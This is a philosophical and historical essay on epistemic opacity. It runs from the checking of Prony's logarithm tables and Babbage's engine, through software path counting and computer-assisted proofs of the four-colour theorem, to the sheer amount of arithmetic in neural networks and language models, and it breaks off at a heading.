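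Babbage told Davy that he could check a whole page by comparing its last number with one calculated beforehand. If the two agreed, he wrote, "the whole page must be correct". This is a little too strong, because a machine that added 1 too many in one row and 1 too few in a later one would end on the right number. A copying error that isn't carried into later calculations would also leave the last number unchanged, which is one reason Babbage wanted the engine to set its results in type. He had seen the errors that copying and printing could introduce, as a friend had found more than 500 in a set of published astronomical tables.

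Babbage expected the engine to reduce Prony's staff from 96 people to twelve. If Roegel is right about the third section, the original staff numbered fewer than forty, so the saving would have been smaller. Babbage also thought the second section could calculate fewer starting values, perhaps one for every 600 or 800 rows, since the machine could easily do the extra additions. That would have reduced the checking too, but it would have required more digits. An error in the starting value of the third difference grows by a factor of about 1.3 million in the logarithm over 200 rows and about 85 million over 800, so the engine would have needed roughly two more digits in that column to be as accurate.

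### Whether the engine copied the office

In *The Eye of the Master*, a history of artificial intelligence, Pasquinelli argues that Babbage took from Smith a "labour theory of automation", in which a machine takes over an existing division of labour. The book's title refers to an owner's or manager's view of the whole. In *A Nitpicky post on Matteo Pasquinelli's The Eye of the Master*, Schliesser objects that this view is Babbage's and that readers may think it was Smith's. Babbage wrote that the division of labour "suggests the contrivance of tools and machinery". He also credited improvements to an "intelligent workman", where Smith had written of common workmen and a boy who wanted to play. Schliesser suspects that Pasquinelli read Smith through Babbage.

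Schliesser's argument about Smith is the stronger one, but he says it leaves Pasquinelli's main thesis intact. That thesis fits much of what Babbage wrote. Babbage compared Prony to someone setting up a cotton mill, who draws the plans, hires engineers to build the machines, and hires less skilled people to run them. He also said that a calculating engine would replace Prony's whole third section.

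It is less certain that the office gave him the idea for the engine. Roegel says that Prony's methods influenced Babbage directly, "or at least, they added nicely" to his plans. Babbage apparently did not mention the tables before 1822, when he already had a working model. The method of differences was also older than Prony's office, and Babbage's letter cites English tables that Charles Hutton had calculated with it. Babbage may therefore have begun the engine as a way to mechanise an old method, and used Prony's staff as a convenient example of what it would save.

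The question matters for opacity because when a machine is designed from a plan, at least one person understands all of it at the start. Babbage could explain every wheel of his engine because he had decided what each one was for. The boy's string on the fire-engine was not designed by anyone with that kind of understanding.

### Why the work was open to checking

Babbage says that the second section could verify the calculations without repeating, "or even examining", all of the third section's work. He doesn't list what made this possible, but his account and the arithmetic suggest five conditions:

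- The computers followed a stated rule, so there was something to check their work against.
- Each step had a known purpose. A number in the second column was a first difference and nothing else, so a checker could say what it ought to be.
- Checking cost less than calculating, because one directly calculated value could expose a mistake in any of the rows leading up to it.
- All the results came back to one place, where someone could compare them.
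- The people in that place had the training to read them, and could tell a rounding difference from a mistake.

The last two conditions often depend on the same person. Babbage mentions that English watchmaking had 102 branches, each with its own apprentices, and that only the watch-finisher, who put the parts together, could work in any branch but his own. If a watch ran slow, he was the only one who could tell whose part was at fault. Without him, workers in the other 101 branches could each show that they had done their own job properly and still not know why the watch was slow.

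Strictly speaking, the second section did not survey the tables, because it used a mathematical short cut. But at Roegel's rate of 100 values a day, going through all 400,000 values once would take 4,000 days of work, which is about thirteen years for one mathematician working 300 days a year, or 200 days for twenty people. The tables were therefore surveyable in principle, even within ordinary human limits, unlike the rent simulation, which would take one clerk 167 years.

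### Errors in the great tables

Besides using the short cut, Prony had two workshops do all the calculations separately, and the second section compared the results. This check doubled the third section's work, but it could catch copying errors that the short cut would miss.

The Scottish mathematician Edward Sang, who calculated even larger tables with his daughters, did not believe that the checks had worked. In *Remarks on the Great Logarithmic and Trigonometrical Tables*, he described connecting each prime number with two different sets of other primes, in effect calculating every logarithm twice by separate routes. He objected that a computer in Prony's office had to fill in many rows before finding out whether they were right. Sang became convinced that the computers had dealt with this by exchanging and correcting one another's sheets. If so, agreement between the two workshops would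 be very weak evidence that the tables were correct.

Sang had never seen the tables. The French engineer Lefort, who had studied them for several months in the 1850s, replied to him in print. Roegel, who has also examined both surviving sets, considers Sang's criticism exaggerated. He concludes from the close agreement between the two sets that someone must have checked them well, and he thinks the second section would probably have noticed if computers had exchanged their sheets.

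Roegel's own findings give Sang some support, however. In many places a computer calculated backwards for a few rows from the next known value, and Roegel thinks this was done to cover up an error. It hides the mismatch in the middle of the run, where there is no directly calculated value to check against. These backward runs nearly always occur in both sets. One workshop may have copied the other, as Sang suspected, or both may have received the same faulty starting values and dealt with them in the same way. In another of the tables, at least one person evidently decided to conceal an error.

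The rule was also less definite than Babbage's description suggests. Roegel found that some computers rounded each difference before adding it, while others kept an extra digit. In his reconstruction, the first method gives 6204 as the last four digits for 10,200 and the second gives 6186; the correct digits are 6192. Two computers could therefore differ by 18 in the last place without either having added wrongly. Some of the variations made the results more accurate, which may be why the second section allowed them.

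The two sets disagree most clearly in the 19-decimal logarithms of the first 10,000 numbers, which members of the second section probably calculated themselves. Roegel compared 120 of these logarithms, for the odd numbers from 1163 to 1401, and found that the sets differed in 114 cases. Most of the values were right in one set, and almost all were wrong in the other. Anyone who compared the sets to the last digit would have seen the differences at once. But most of the errors are a few units in the nineteenth decimal, and Prony was aiming for only twelve correct decimals, so the section may have seen the differences and ignored them.

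That decision caused trouble later. In 1816 Adrien-Marie Legendre, one of the mathematicians of the first section, published some of these logarithms with all 19 decimals, including more than twenty errors among the same 120 numbers. Roegel remarks that Legendre should have known better. Legendre had all the training that the last of the five conditions requires, but training does not help a reader who forgets how many of the digits were meant to be correct.

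Some errors would have survived even an honest comparison. Prony's formula for the sixth difference left out some very small terms, which made it wrong by about one unit near 10,000. Two workshops using the same formula would make the same error, so their results would agree. In this case the effect on the logarithm is less than one unit in the fourteenth decimal, so it did no harm. Babbage knew the general danger and wrote of errors in printed tables that "independent computers using the same tables will agree in the same errors". Sang's practice of using two routes to each logarithm offers better protection than Prony's two workshops, because it makes the methods independent as well as the people.

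Roegel reports that the error in the tables stays below the intended limit almost everywhere, which suggests that they were good enough for their purpose. But the checking was less orderly than Babbage believed.

### An engine that changes its law

Babbage later described a case in which checking the numbers would mislead the person doing it. In the *Ninth Bridgewater Treatise* (1837), he imagined a calculating engine that follows one law for millions of terms and then switches to another. A spectator who had watched from the start would reasonably expect the first law to continue and would take the change for a fault or a miracle, even though the maker had set the engine to change at that point.

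Babbage's theological aim was to show that an apparent miracle could be part of a plan laid down from the beginning. Schaffer (2007), in *OK COMPUTER*, places this argument in the politics of early industrial Britain, where Babbage and his allies used calculating machines to show that seemingly capricious change could be the programmed result of an intelligent mechanism.

Babbage gave a smaller example, though he did not present it as one, in a note to *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures*. The finished part of his engine had calculated a series that begins 0, 0, 1, 14, 70, 230, 495, 916, 1,504, 2,340. Its third differences are 11, 31, 61, 1, 51, 11 and 81. A patient spectator might notice that each is 1 plus ten times the last digit of the corresponding sum in the sequence 1, 1 + 2, 1 + 2 + 3 and so on, which gives 1, 3, 6, 10, 15, 21 and 28. The next sum is 36, so the next third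 difference should be 61 and the next value 3,485, but the engine gave 3,486. Babbage's formula for the series contains a term that adds 1 after every ten values, which the first ten values would not have revealed.

A spectator who trusted the differences would conclude that a wheel had slipped at the eleventh value. Only someone who already knows what the differences should be can use the method of differences to find errors, so the method depends on the first of the five conditions, a stated rule that the checker has seen. Watching a longer run of numbers would not solve the problem completely, because the engine might always be set to change at the next term.

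This is the same kind of opacity as the benefit office's secret savings limit. The maker could remove it with a one-sentence explanation, or the spectator could open the engine and see how it was set.

A person can also know a law without knowing everything that follows from it. Schaffer recounts that Alan Turing, a mathematician who helped to found computer science, said that machines whose laws never varied had occasionally surprised him. Babbage could foresee that his series would gain an extra 1 at the eleventh value, because he had put the term there, but he could not have named the hundredth value without working it out or letting the engine do so. The maker's advantage in the Bridgewater case is that he can tell a correct result from a fault, even when he did not know the result beforehand.

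### One roof, one plan and the price of a check

Schliesser argues in *On How the Division of Intellectual Labor Becomes Self-Undermining* that what matters is whether checking is worth its cost. This view relies on Prony's tables as an example of work that was spread across many people but could still be checked.

The tables are a weaker counterexample to Smith than Schliesser supposes. Roegel places the work at the offices of the land survey in the Palais Bourbon in Paris, where the human computers worked for one employer and followed one plan. This concentrated division of labour has little in common with the division of labour among the thousands of strangers who contribute to a labourer's coat.

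Schliesser's conclusion is stronger than his example, because the common plan did much more than the shared building to make the checking easy. The plan determined which results the checkers could compare. If Prony had sent the starting values by post to twenty computers in twenty towns, the second section could have checked the returned sheets in the same way. If he had kept everyone in the Palais Bourbon but given them no directly calculated values to aim for, someone would have had to repeat the sums.

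As a rough estimate, if each of the 950 directly calculated logarithms, with its differences, took as much effort as twenty ordinary ones, together they took as much as 19,000 ordinary values, a tenth of the 190,000 they helped to check. The duplicate set took the effort of another 190,000. An office that wanted tables for everyday use might have skipped the duplicate set, but the French government wanted the most accurate tables anyone had ever made, so it paid for both checks.

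The benefit is harder to estimate, and people can misjudge it badly. Paper money collapsed while the printer was at work, and Prony's full tables never appeared in print. *Un « éléphant blanc » en pleine Révolution française* (2012) treats them as a white elephant, an expensive project that came to nothing. The manuscript was of some use, however, because the astronomer Delambre used it to check another set of decimal tables before publication. The money spent on checking Prony's work therefore also reduced the cost of checking the other tables.

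Schliesser raises a problem that a simple comparison of costs leaves out. A ruler who cannot see what is happening in a large country appoints officials to find out, but then he cannot see what the officials are doing, and the same is true of any inspectors he appoints to watch them. Prony's second section had this problem on a small scale, since it supervised the third section but no fourth group supervised it. The first 10,000 logarithms, where the two sets disagree so often, seem to have been the second section's own work.

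### Who knows that an entry is right

Suppose an astronomer looks up the logarithm of 10,137 in Prony's tables and finds the correct value. The computer who wrote it down may not have known what a logarithm is. The second section may have compared the end of his run with the next direct value without looking closely at this row. The mathematicians who chose the formula probably never saw the number. It is hard to say which of them could have told the astronomer why he should believe the value.

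Shieber (2013), in *Toward a truly social epistemology*, draws on Babbage's account of divided mental labour to criticise an assumption common among philosophers about testimony, the knowledge that people get from what others tell them. The assumption, which he calls the personalist requirement, is roughly that when someone is justified in accepting what others report, the justification must come from some individual person. Shieber thinks this fails to account for how people acquire and pass on knowledge, and proposes that the warrant for a belief can be socially distributed. On this view, the astronomer can have good grounds to rely on the table because of how the office divided and compared its work, even if nobody in the office had sufficient grounds for that entry.

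A defender of the personalist requirement could reply that Prony did not need to have seen the entry, because he knew how the office worked and could vouch for its tables in general. This is a reasonable reply, but Prony's confidence also depended on the second section reporting mismatches and the two workshops staying apart, and he could not watch everyone all the time.

Schliesser claims that a master mathematician could in principle have checked every step. Shieber's view is compatible with this, because it concerns what justified people in using the tables, not what someone could have checked given thirteen years. Being able to check every step was still useful in practice, because anyone who doubted the logarithm of 10,137, for example, could recalculate it in an afternoon.

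Sang's accusation shows a weakness in distributed warrant. If two computers in different workshops had compared sheets and settled on the same figure, the agreement between the sets would no longer have been evidence that the figure was right. The two men would have known they had compared sheets, but Prony and everyone who later used the tables could not have told from the numbers.

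## Programs and proofs with too many steps to check

One mathematician would have needed about thirteen years to go through all of Prony's values. Electronic computers made far longer calculations routine, but the individual steps are no harder to understand. Each is still an addition, a comparison or a move in an argument, and a trained person can say what it is for and whether it is right. In many programs and some mathematical proofs, the main obstacle to checking the whole is the number of steps. This obstacle is less serious if the checker can find a way to cover many steps at once.

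### Counting paths

A program branches wherever it tests a condition and then does one thing or another. A benefit program might ask whether the claimant is over 65, and then whether she has children. Two such questions give four paths through the program, and every further independent question doubles the number. Symons and Horner (2019), in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*, put this in a formula: a program of M lines with a two-way choice every N lines has 2^(M/N) paths. With 1,000 lines and a choice every ten lines, the number of paths is

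2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁰.

A machine that tested a billion paths a second would need about 4 × 10¹³ years to test them all, some 3,000 times the age of the universe. A program of 1,000 lines is short compared with large scientific simulators, which often have 100,000.

Symons and Horner (2016), in *Software Error as a Limit to Inquiry for Finite Agents*, had already asked whether a being without human limits could do better. Their imaginary agent is limited only by mathematics, the speed of light and the finite life of its universe. It could run many tests at once, but they argue that the time needed to collect the reports in one place grows in proportion to their number. This is too pessimistic, because machines could combine the reports in pairs, and 100 rounds of pairing would be enough for 2¹⁰⁰ reports. The amount of equipment is a better reason for doubt, since 2¹⁰⁰ testing machines of one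 gram each would weigh about two-thirds as much as Jupiter.

The same paper puts the limit for human testers at a program of about 300 lines with 30 choices, and says that testing every combination would take five to ten years. It gives 2³⁰ as roughly 10⁸, but the correct figure is about 10⁹, which would take 34 years at one test a second. A computer could run that many short tests within an hour, but people would still have to decide what the right result of each should be.

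The formula holds only if the choices are independent. Suppose a program sorts people by age by asking up to 100 questions ("under 1?", "under 2?" and so on) and stops at the first yes. It has 100 conditions but only 101 paths. Symons and Horner are therefore wrong to say that the number of paths always grows at least exponentially with the number of conditions, although in ordinary software it often does.

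Path counting also concerns the program as a whole rather than any single result. A 1,000-line program without loops carries out at most 1,000 instructions for any one claimant, so an adviser could follow that claimant's path in a day or two. But he could not follow the paths of all possible claimants to check that the program would treat each of them correctly. The benefit office's rent simulation has the opposite problem, because its program is short but a single run is too long to check.

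Sometimes a short argument covers every path through a program, and no tests are needed. Suppose a program starts with a total of 0 and makes 100 independent choices, each of which adds either 1 or 2. It has 2¹⁰⁰ paths, but each choice raises the lowest possible total by 1 and the highest by 2, so the final total must lie between 100 and 200.

Computer scientists have built tools that look for such arguments or examine all the states a program can be in. One family of methods, model checking, compares a description of those states with a list of requirements. Symons and Horner acknowledge that it has worked for some device drivers, the small programs that control equipment such as printers. But they point out that a complete description of a large program is at least as big as its set of paths, and that methods that avoid such a description restrict what programmers may write. The checking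 tool is also software, so it has to be checked too. They estimate that a tool needs at least 10⁴⁵ paths just to read a program in a common language such as C++. They also doubt that a sample of tested paths can represent the rest, because a program's errors may not be spread at random.

### Ten small programs instead of one large one

Newman (2015), in *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt*, calls following every path through a program "an impossible feat, but unnecessary in well architected software". Good programmers divide a large program into modules, each with a limited job and a clear description of its inputs and outputs. Newman argues that if a large program is opaque, the cause is its developers' failure to divide it properly, not its size.

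The saving can be enormous. If the 100 choices fall into ten modules of ten, and no module affects how another one works, a tester can check each module separately. This takes

10 × 2¹⁰ = 10,240 tests

instead of 1.3 × 10³⁰. At one test a minute, a person could finish in a little over four working weeks.

Modules usually affect one another, because one passes its results to the next. If each module's behaviour also depends on k yes-or-no values from the others, the tester has to try every module with every combination of those values, which takes 10 × 2^(10+k) tests. When k is three, that is 81,920 tests, still easy for a computer. When k is twenty, it is about ten billion, and if every module depends on all 90 choices made elsewhere, dividing the program saves no tests. Newman's argument therefore depends on how much the modules pass to one another.

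The tester must also check that the modules define the data they pass to each other in the same way. If one module calculates a household's income per month and the next treats that figure as income per week, both can pass all their own tests, but every household will look more than four times as rich as it is. A programmer who compared written descriptions of the two modules would find the mistake quickly, provided that such descriptions existed.

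In *Can we trust Big Data?*, Symons and Alvarado reply to the modular argument by arguing that connecting reliable modules creates new, untested paths, and that most real software grows as a patchwork. They also describe Google Flu Trends, a service that estimated the spread of influenza from people's Google searches. In one period it overestimated flu 100 times out of 108. Researchers disagreed about the cause, but one group suspected Google's own changes to the search engine, which influenced what people searched for and therefore the data the flu tracker used. If this is right, the two systems were interfering with each other even though each worked as intended.

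Their other example, climate modelling, is less convincing. They complain that decades of integrating many models have improved accuracy by only about a day per decade. But that figure is for *weather* forecasts, which have become useful about a day further ahead each decade. Forecasters regard this as a success, and it is little evidence of whether software modules fit together.

Newman cites evidence that connections between modules cause much of the trouble, from a study by Li and colleagues of one large system over many releases. Defects that involved more than one component needed over 20 times as many changes to correct as defects within a single component, and were six to eight times more likely to survive into the next release. Newman takes this as a reason to design the connections carefully. It equally supports Symons and Alvarado's view that software in use has many defects of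 this sort.

Newman and his opponents also disagree about whether some subjects can be modelled in clean modules. The philosophers of science Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg had argued that the parts of a climate model interact so constantly that nobody can trace a wrong result to one of them. Newman blames poor practice, such as botched code that programmers add to get a model working and later cannot remove. He is probably right about much of the code. But the ocean and the atmosphere are always exchanging heat and water, so a module for one needs a lot of input from the other, however well the programmers work.

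Durán and Formanek raise a different objection to Newman. They argue that good software engineering itself creates opacity because it deliberately hides information. A programmer who uses a module for calculating tax sees its inputs and outputs but not the calculation. The programming language also hides how the machine stores the numbers. Durán and Formanek conclude that a programmer will often be unable to relate the program to what physically happens in the computer.

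Newman is right about a programmer who has to find and correct errors, as long as the modules are loosely connected and their descriptions are reliable. Hiding the other modules lets her work on one at a time. Durán and Formanek are right about someone who wants to justify a result all the way down to the machine, since she would have to open every module and could not do so for all of them, even though she could for any one. Neither argument addresses the length of a run, because the rent simulation would take just as many operations even with perfect modules.

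### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians faced the same difficulty in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem with the help of a computer. According to the theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions that share a border have the same colour. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) traces the problem to Francis Guthrie, who noticed in 1852 that he needed only four colours for the counties of England.

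The proof starts by supposing that some maps need a fifth colour, and considers the smallest of them. In *Formal Proof*, Gonthier gives a form of Leonhard Euler's formula for maps in which three regions meet at every corner: the average number of neighbours is 6 − 12/F, where F is the number of regions. A cube, for example, has six faces with four neighbours each, and 6 − 12/6 = 4. The average is always below six, so some region must have five neighbours or fewer.

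If that region has only three neighbours, removing it leaves a map that can be coloured with four colours, because the original was the smallest map that needed five. The three neighbours use at most three of those colours, so one is left for the region when it is put back. The original map therefore needs only four colours, which contradicts the assumption that it needed five. In 1879 Alfred Kempe extended this argument to regions with four and five neighbours by swapping colours along chains of regions. Eleven years later Percy Heawood found that the swaps could fail when there were five neighbours.

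Appel and Haken replaced the troublesome region with a list of 1,482 larger arrangements, called configurations. To prove that there is no counterexample, they had to show that a smallest one would contain at least one configuration on the list and that it could not contain any of them. A computer went through the possible colourings around each configuration. A simpler proof published in 1997 needed only 633 configurations, but Gonthier reports that 137 of them involve about 20 million cases each, which makes about 2.7 billion cases. At ten seconds per case, the clerk who would need 167 years for the rent simulation would need about 3,800 years for these.

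Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this proof is not surveyable. He described it as a traditional proof with a gap, which a well-designed experiment fills. On this view, mathematicians who accept the theorem rely partly on evidence about how a machine behaved, as a physicist relies on an instrument. Secco and Pereira (2017) examine how the dispute came to involve Ludwig Wittgenstein's distinction between proofs and experiments.

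Paul Teller objected in 1980 that Tymoczko had misdescribed the proof. In Beisbart's summary, Teller held that Appel and Haken *did* survey all the configurations, using a computer. On this view, a computer is one more aid, like the paper and printed tables mathematicians had always used.

The two philosophers agree about what happened in 1976. They disagree about which limits to assume, because a person can survey the proof with a computer but not with pencil and paper. However, computers differ from paper in a way that favours Tymoczko, since the mathematician cannot redo the computer's work herself, even for a single item. Someone who doubted an entry in Prony's tables could recalculate it in an afternoon, whereas one of the largest configurations in the 1997 proof would take the clerk 28 years.

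Appel and Haken noted that many mathematicians were dismayed by the use of computers and by the length of the calculations. Some worried that a surge of electricity might make the machine miss the one configuration that mattered. Running the program again would address that worry, but not programmer mistakes, which Gonthier calls the most common cause of "computer" error. The program would repeat the same mistake each time. Prony's two workshops had the same weakness when they used the same faulty formula. According to *the four color theorem* (2009), the Appel and Haken proof contained errors of detail and needed repairs, though the theorem still held.

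### A proof that a program can check

Gonthier, a computer scientist, completed a different kind of proof in 2005, a formal proof, which spells out the argument in a language with fixed rules so that a program can check whether each step follows from earlier ones. He used a system called Coq. He began in 2000 with part of the computer code from the 1997 proof and showed that it met its specification, the statement of what the code was supposed to do. This left open whether the specification was the right one, so he had to formalise the whole proof of the theorem, including the parts that earlier mathematicians had argued in words.

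In the formal proof, Gonthier showed that whenever a particular checking procedure approves a configuration, that configuration cannot occur in a smallest counterexample. Each configuration then needs only a run of the procedure. Coq treats the run as a calculation, like working out that 2 + 2 is 4, and leaves no record of it in the finished proof. A printout of the proof would therefore not contain the 20 million cases for a reader to check.

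Coq's checker is easier to trust than Appel and Haken's program because it is used on many unrelated proofs, which gives people many more chances to notice an error than a program written for one job. Gonthier's answer to who checks the checker is therefore partly empirical. It does not refute Symons and Horner, who could say that nobody has followed every path through the checker. But a doubter now has one widely used program to examine, along with the computer it runs on and a statement of the theorem short enough to read.

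Tymoczko's point about experience also still holds, since the mathematician relies on a machine working properly. A formal proof may not help her understand *why* four colours are enough. Carsten Thomassen helped produce another computer proof, which appeared online in March 2026, and told Quanta Magazine that he would still like a proof that does not use a computer.

A long proof can still teach mathematicians a good deal. The 2026 proof uses 8,202 configurations, far more than earlier proofs, because it needs ones that a computer can deal with at the same time. It gives a method for colouring a map of n regions in about n log n steps, where the 1997 proof needed about n². For a million regions, that is roughly 20 million steps instead of a trillion. It also revealed structure in parts of maps that earlier proofs had ignored. Gonthier found that spelling out every step of his proof forced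 him to look for simplifications, and he discovered some new mathematics on the way.

### Answers without a route

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Many come with formal proofs in Lean, a proof assistant like Coq. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

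A formal proof greatly reduces the work of checking such a manuscript, but a person still has to compare the formal statement with the one in the text. In Lean's standard library, for example, any number divided by zero is zero, so a formal statement containing a fraction may cover a case outside the intended claim. If a manuscript has no formal proof, a specialist has to read all of it. If each took two weeks, 722 such manuscripts would take one reader about 30 working years.

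In an interview that Schliesser discussed in March 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao had already compared AI systems that produce proofs to a helicopter that sets a traveller down at the destination. A mathematician who walks there takes wrong turnings and learns the landscape, and Tao thinks much of the value of research comes from doing so. One reader of Schliesser's post suggested a teleporter as a better comparison, since people can at least watch a helicopter's flight. Tao also complained that AI tools do not rate their own confidence accurately, so a user cannot tell a firm result from a guess.

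Schliesser concludes that an answer is fragile if nobody can survey the steps that led to it, and that checking will take more resources as AI systems use up the easier problems. This conflates the system's search for a proof, which may be entirely opaque, with the proof itself, which leads from the assumptions to the theorem. A reader who has the complete proof can check it without knowing anything about the search, just as she can check a proof of Euler's without knowing how he thought of it. The theorem is then no more fragile than any other, and the system's confidence in it doesn't matter.

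Schliesser's conclusion fits better where the system gives only an answer, or where its proof is so long or unfamiliar that few people can read it. Tao's point about the journey applies in every case, because a formal proof establishes that the theorem is true but does not show which other approaches failed.

### When checking is cheaper than finding

It is often much easier to check an answer than to find it. Suppose someone asks for two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is 8051. A patient person could try dividing 8051 by each prime number in turn, and would succeed at the twenty-third attempt, with 83. Anyone who receives the answer can check it with one multiplication:

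83 × 97 = 8051.

The check is equally good whether the person who supplied the numbers guessed them or noticed that 8051 is 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which is (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). A clever method can therefore make a long search unnecessary. But if the two factors are suitably chosen primes of 300 digits each, nobody knows a method that would find them on ordinary computers in a practical time, although a computer can multiply them in a fraction of a second.

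Some claims about map colouring are easier to check than others. Someone who claims that a particular map of 1,000 regions can be coloured with three colours can hand over the coloured map. Such a map has at most 2,994 pairs of neighbouring regions, so the clerk could compare the colours of every pair in a little over eight hours. A claim that three colours are not enough is also easy to check if the map contains an obvious obstacle, such as a region with a ring of five neighbours around it. The ring alone needs three colours, so the region in the middle needs a fourth. But nobody knows a short check that works for every map that needs more than three colours.

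The rent simulation, as the office uses it, also lacks a short check. The claimant's household ran short in 2,860 of 10,000 simulated futures. If the office shows her one of those 2,860, she can check it, but to confirm the total, someone has to go through the other futures as well. Prony's checkers had an easier task, because a single value calculated directly could expose a mistake in any of the 200 rows before it.

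Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato studied the difference between checking and finding for statements about programs, such as "the total is never more than 200". They ask what a computer can do at all, however long it takes. They prove that if the possible statements form a finite list, finding a true one is no harder in this sense than checking one, because a computer can check each statement in turn. They contrast this with an infinite list, where such a search might never end. The possible factors of 8051 and of the 600-digit number form finite lists, so finding the factors is harder than checking them only because time is limited.

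### Limits that more time does not remove

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. His proof assumes that such a method, H, exists and derives a contradiction. With H, one could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to determine whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. D loops forever if H determines that the program would stop, and stops at once if H determines that it would not.

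D can be given its own text as input. If H then outputs that D stops, D runs forever, and if H outputs that D runs forever, D stops. H is wrong in both cases, so no method can correctly determine whether every program stops. This is true however fast the machine is and however long its user is willing to wait.

The result extends to almost any question about what programs do. Suppose the benefit office wants a method that can tell, for any program, whether it will ever send a wrongful refusal. A programmer could take any program that sends no letters and add a final instruction to send a wrongful refusal. The new program would send the refusal exactly when the original program would have stopped. A method that could always predict the refusal could therefore always predict whether a program stops, and Turing proved that no method can do that.

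This limit applies to methods that must work for *all* programs, and some individual programs are still predictable. Anyone who reads the rent simulation's instructions can see that it follows a fixed number of futures for a fixed number of months and then stops. Symons and Horner observe that engineers often set such cases aside, and they argue separately that no software that has to do arithmetic can be completely verified. That claim is too strong if it is about every individual program. The program that adds 1 or 2 a hundred times does arithmetic, and two sentences are enough to prove that its total stays between 100 and 200.

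Turing's proof also assumes a machine with unlimited memory. A real computer has a limited number of possible states, so if it runs forever without new input it must eventually repeat one, and an observer who recorded every state could detect the loop. But even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶, so in practice the number of steps is again the obstacle.

Other processes certainly reach a result, but there seems to be no quicker way to find it than to carry them out. Beisbart mentions the mathematician John Conway's game of life, which takes place on a grid of square cells, each alive or dead and each with eight neighbours. At every step, a live cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step. The rules are simple, but Beisbart points out that people find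 it very hard to understand how the outcomes arise.

Some patterns are easy to predict. Three live cells in a row turn into a column of three, then back into a row, so anyone can say what they will look like after a million steps. But the R-pentomino, a pattern of only five cells, grows and scatters for 1,103 steps before it settles down. Nobody can predict this by looking at the five cells. A clerk who had to examine 1,000 cells at each step could check the whole history in about a year and a half. Like Beisbart's super-scientist Susan, he might then know that every step was right without being able to say how a sixth cell would have changed the outcome.

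Symons and Alvarado use the term weak emergence for patterns that people can discover only by running a simulation, and they add that such patterns cannot be deduced from its elements. This goes too far, because each step in the game of life follows strictly from the one before, so running the game is a long deduction. It is also hard to be sure that no shortcut exists. The programmer Bill Gosper found a way to store the results for blocks of cells and reuse them when the same block reappears, which can skip enormous numbers of steps in regular patterns but helps much less with irregular ones. No shortcut would let us answer every question about the game, because some patterns can carry out any computer program, so Turing's result applies to them too.

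The rent simulation probably has a shortcut. Instead of following 10,000 random futures, the office could calculate the chance that the household is in each possible position after one month, use those figures to calculate the chances after two months, and so on. If there are 2,000 combinations of savings, rent and employment, and ten things can happen in any month, the calculation takes 60 × 2,000 × 10 = 1.2 million steps, each a multiplication and an addition. The clerk could check it in a little over three years instead of 167, and a few dozen clerks could do it within the month the claimant has to appeal. She would then learn whether her household's chance of running short, under the model, was above or below 30 per cent, although the calculation would not reproduce the figure of 2,860, which depends on the random numbers the office drew.

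## Learned models whose steps have no stated meaning

The programmer of the rent simulation could state the purpose of every step. For example, one multiplication adjusts the household's rent for inflation, and an addition then includes the new rent in the household's monthly costs. A trained neural network uses the same kind of arithmetic, but nobody gave its individual steps a purpose, and there may be no one who knows what a particular multiplication is for.

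### Where the weights come from

A programmer who writes "refuse if savings exceed 6,000 euros" can defend the number, or at least point to it in the regulation. The engineers who build a neural network do not usually choose its weights. *Solving the Black Box Problem* points out that they therefore do not fully determine how the network solves its problem.

Training sets the weights through many small corrections. In the simplest possible network, a single weight w multiplies an input x to give the output y = wx. If the engineers want the output t, they can measure the error as L = ½(y − t)². The slope of this error, meaning how fast it changes as w changes, is (y − t)x, and the training procedure moves w a little way in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose x is 2, t is 1 and w starts at 0.3. The output is 0.6 and the slope is −0.4 × 2 = −0.8, so with a step size of 0.1 the new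 weight is

0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.38.

The output rises to 0.76, closer to 1. In a larger network, the procedure finds a slope for every weight and adjusts all the weights together, repeating this for each example.

Past errors therefore explain why the weight is 0.38. They don't show whether the weight helps the network to recognise irregular income, for example, and nobody had to consider that during training.

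Boge and Grünke (2019), in *Computer simulations, Machine Learning and the Laplacean Demon*, argue that this makes training opaque in its own way. Scientists repeatedly intervene to tune a simulation, whereas a network may adjust itself through tens of thousands of rounds without guidance, and no one can tell from its final weights how it arrived at them. In the benefit office's small network, correcting the weights after a single example takes about 30,000 operations, roughly three times as many as computing a score. Fifty passes through the office's 200,000 past decisions would take 300 billion operations, so the clerk who can check a score in four days would need more than 400,000 years to check the training.

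Training is still opaque largely because of its length. Boge and Grünke write that nobody can simply check the records of the training, but engineers can save the starting weights, the order of the examples and any random numbers, and then repeat the training. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described an imaginary being with unlimited powers of calculation. Boge and Grünke call it the Laplacean demon and accept that it could follow every correction to the weights. But the record would still contain no statement of what any weight was for.

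### Three thousand years for one token

Language models involve far more arithmetic than the small network. They produce text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Mistral Large 4, a model from October 2026, has 49 billion active parameters, the weights it uses for any one token. Each takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes

2 × 49 billion = 98 billion operations per token.

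A person doing one operation a second, day and night, would need about 3,100 years to compute one token. The clerk, who is slower and works ordinary hours, would need about 136,000 years for one token and 41 million years for a refusal letter of 300 tokens. These figures are slightly low because they leave out some computation that grows with the length of the text.

A post on the blog Crooked Timber (2026) notes that neither users nor engineers can survey the steps to a language model's output in real time, and questions whether they always could afterwards. The estimate confirms this for one person working by hand. But 1.6 million clerks could check the arithmetic behind one token in a month, so the obstacle is again the amount of work, which is far greater than for the rent simulation.

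Even if they found no mistakes, the claimant would still not know why her claim was refused, as with the small network. Anyone can check that 0.2 × 0.35 is 0.07, but the result does not stand for her rent, her savings or anything else with a name. Beisbart's Susan, who had checked a whole simulation, at least had variables that somebody had defined.

### Representational opacity

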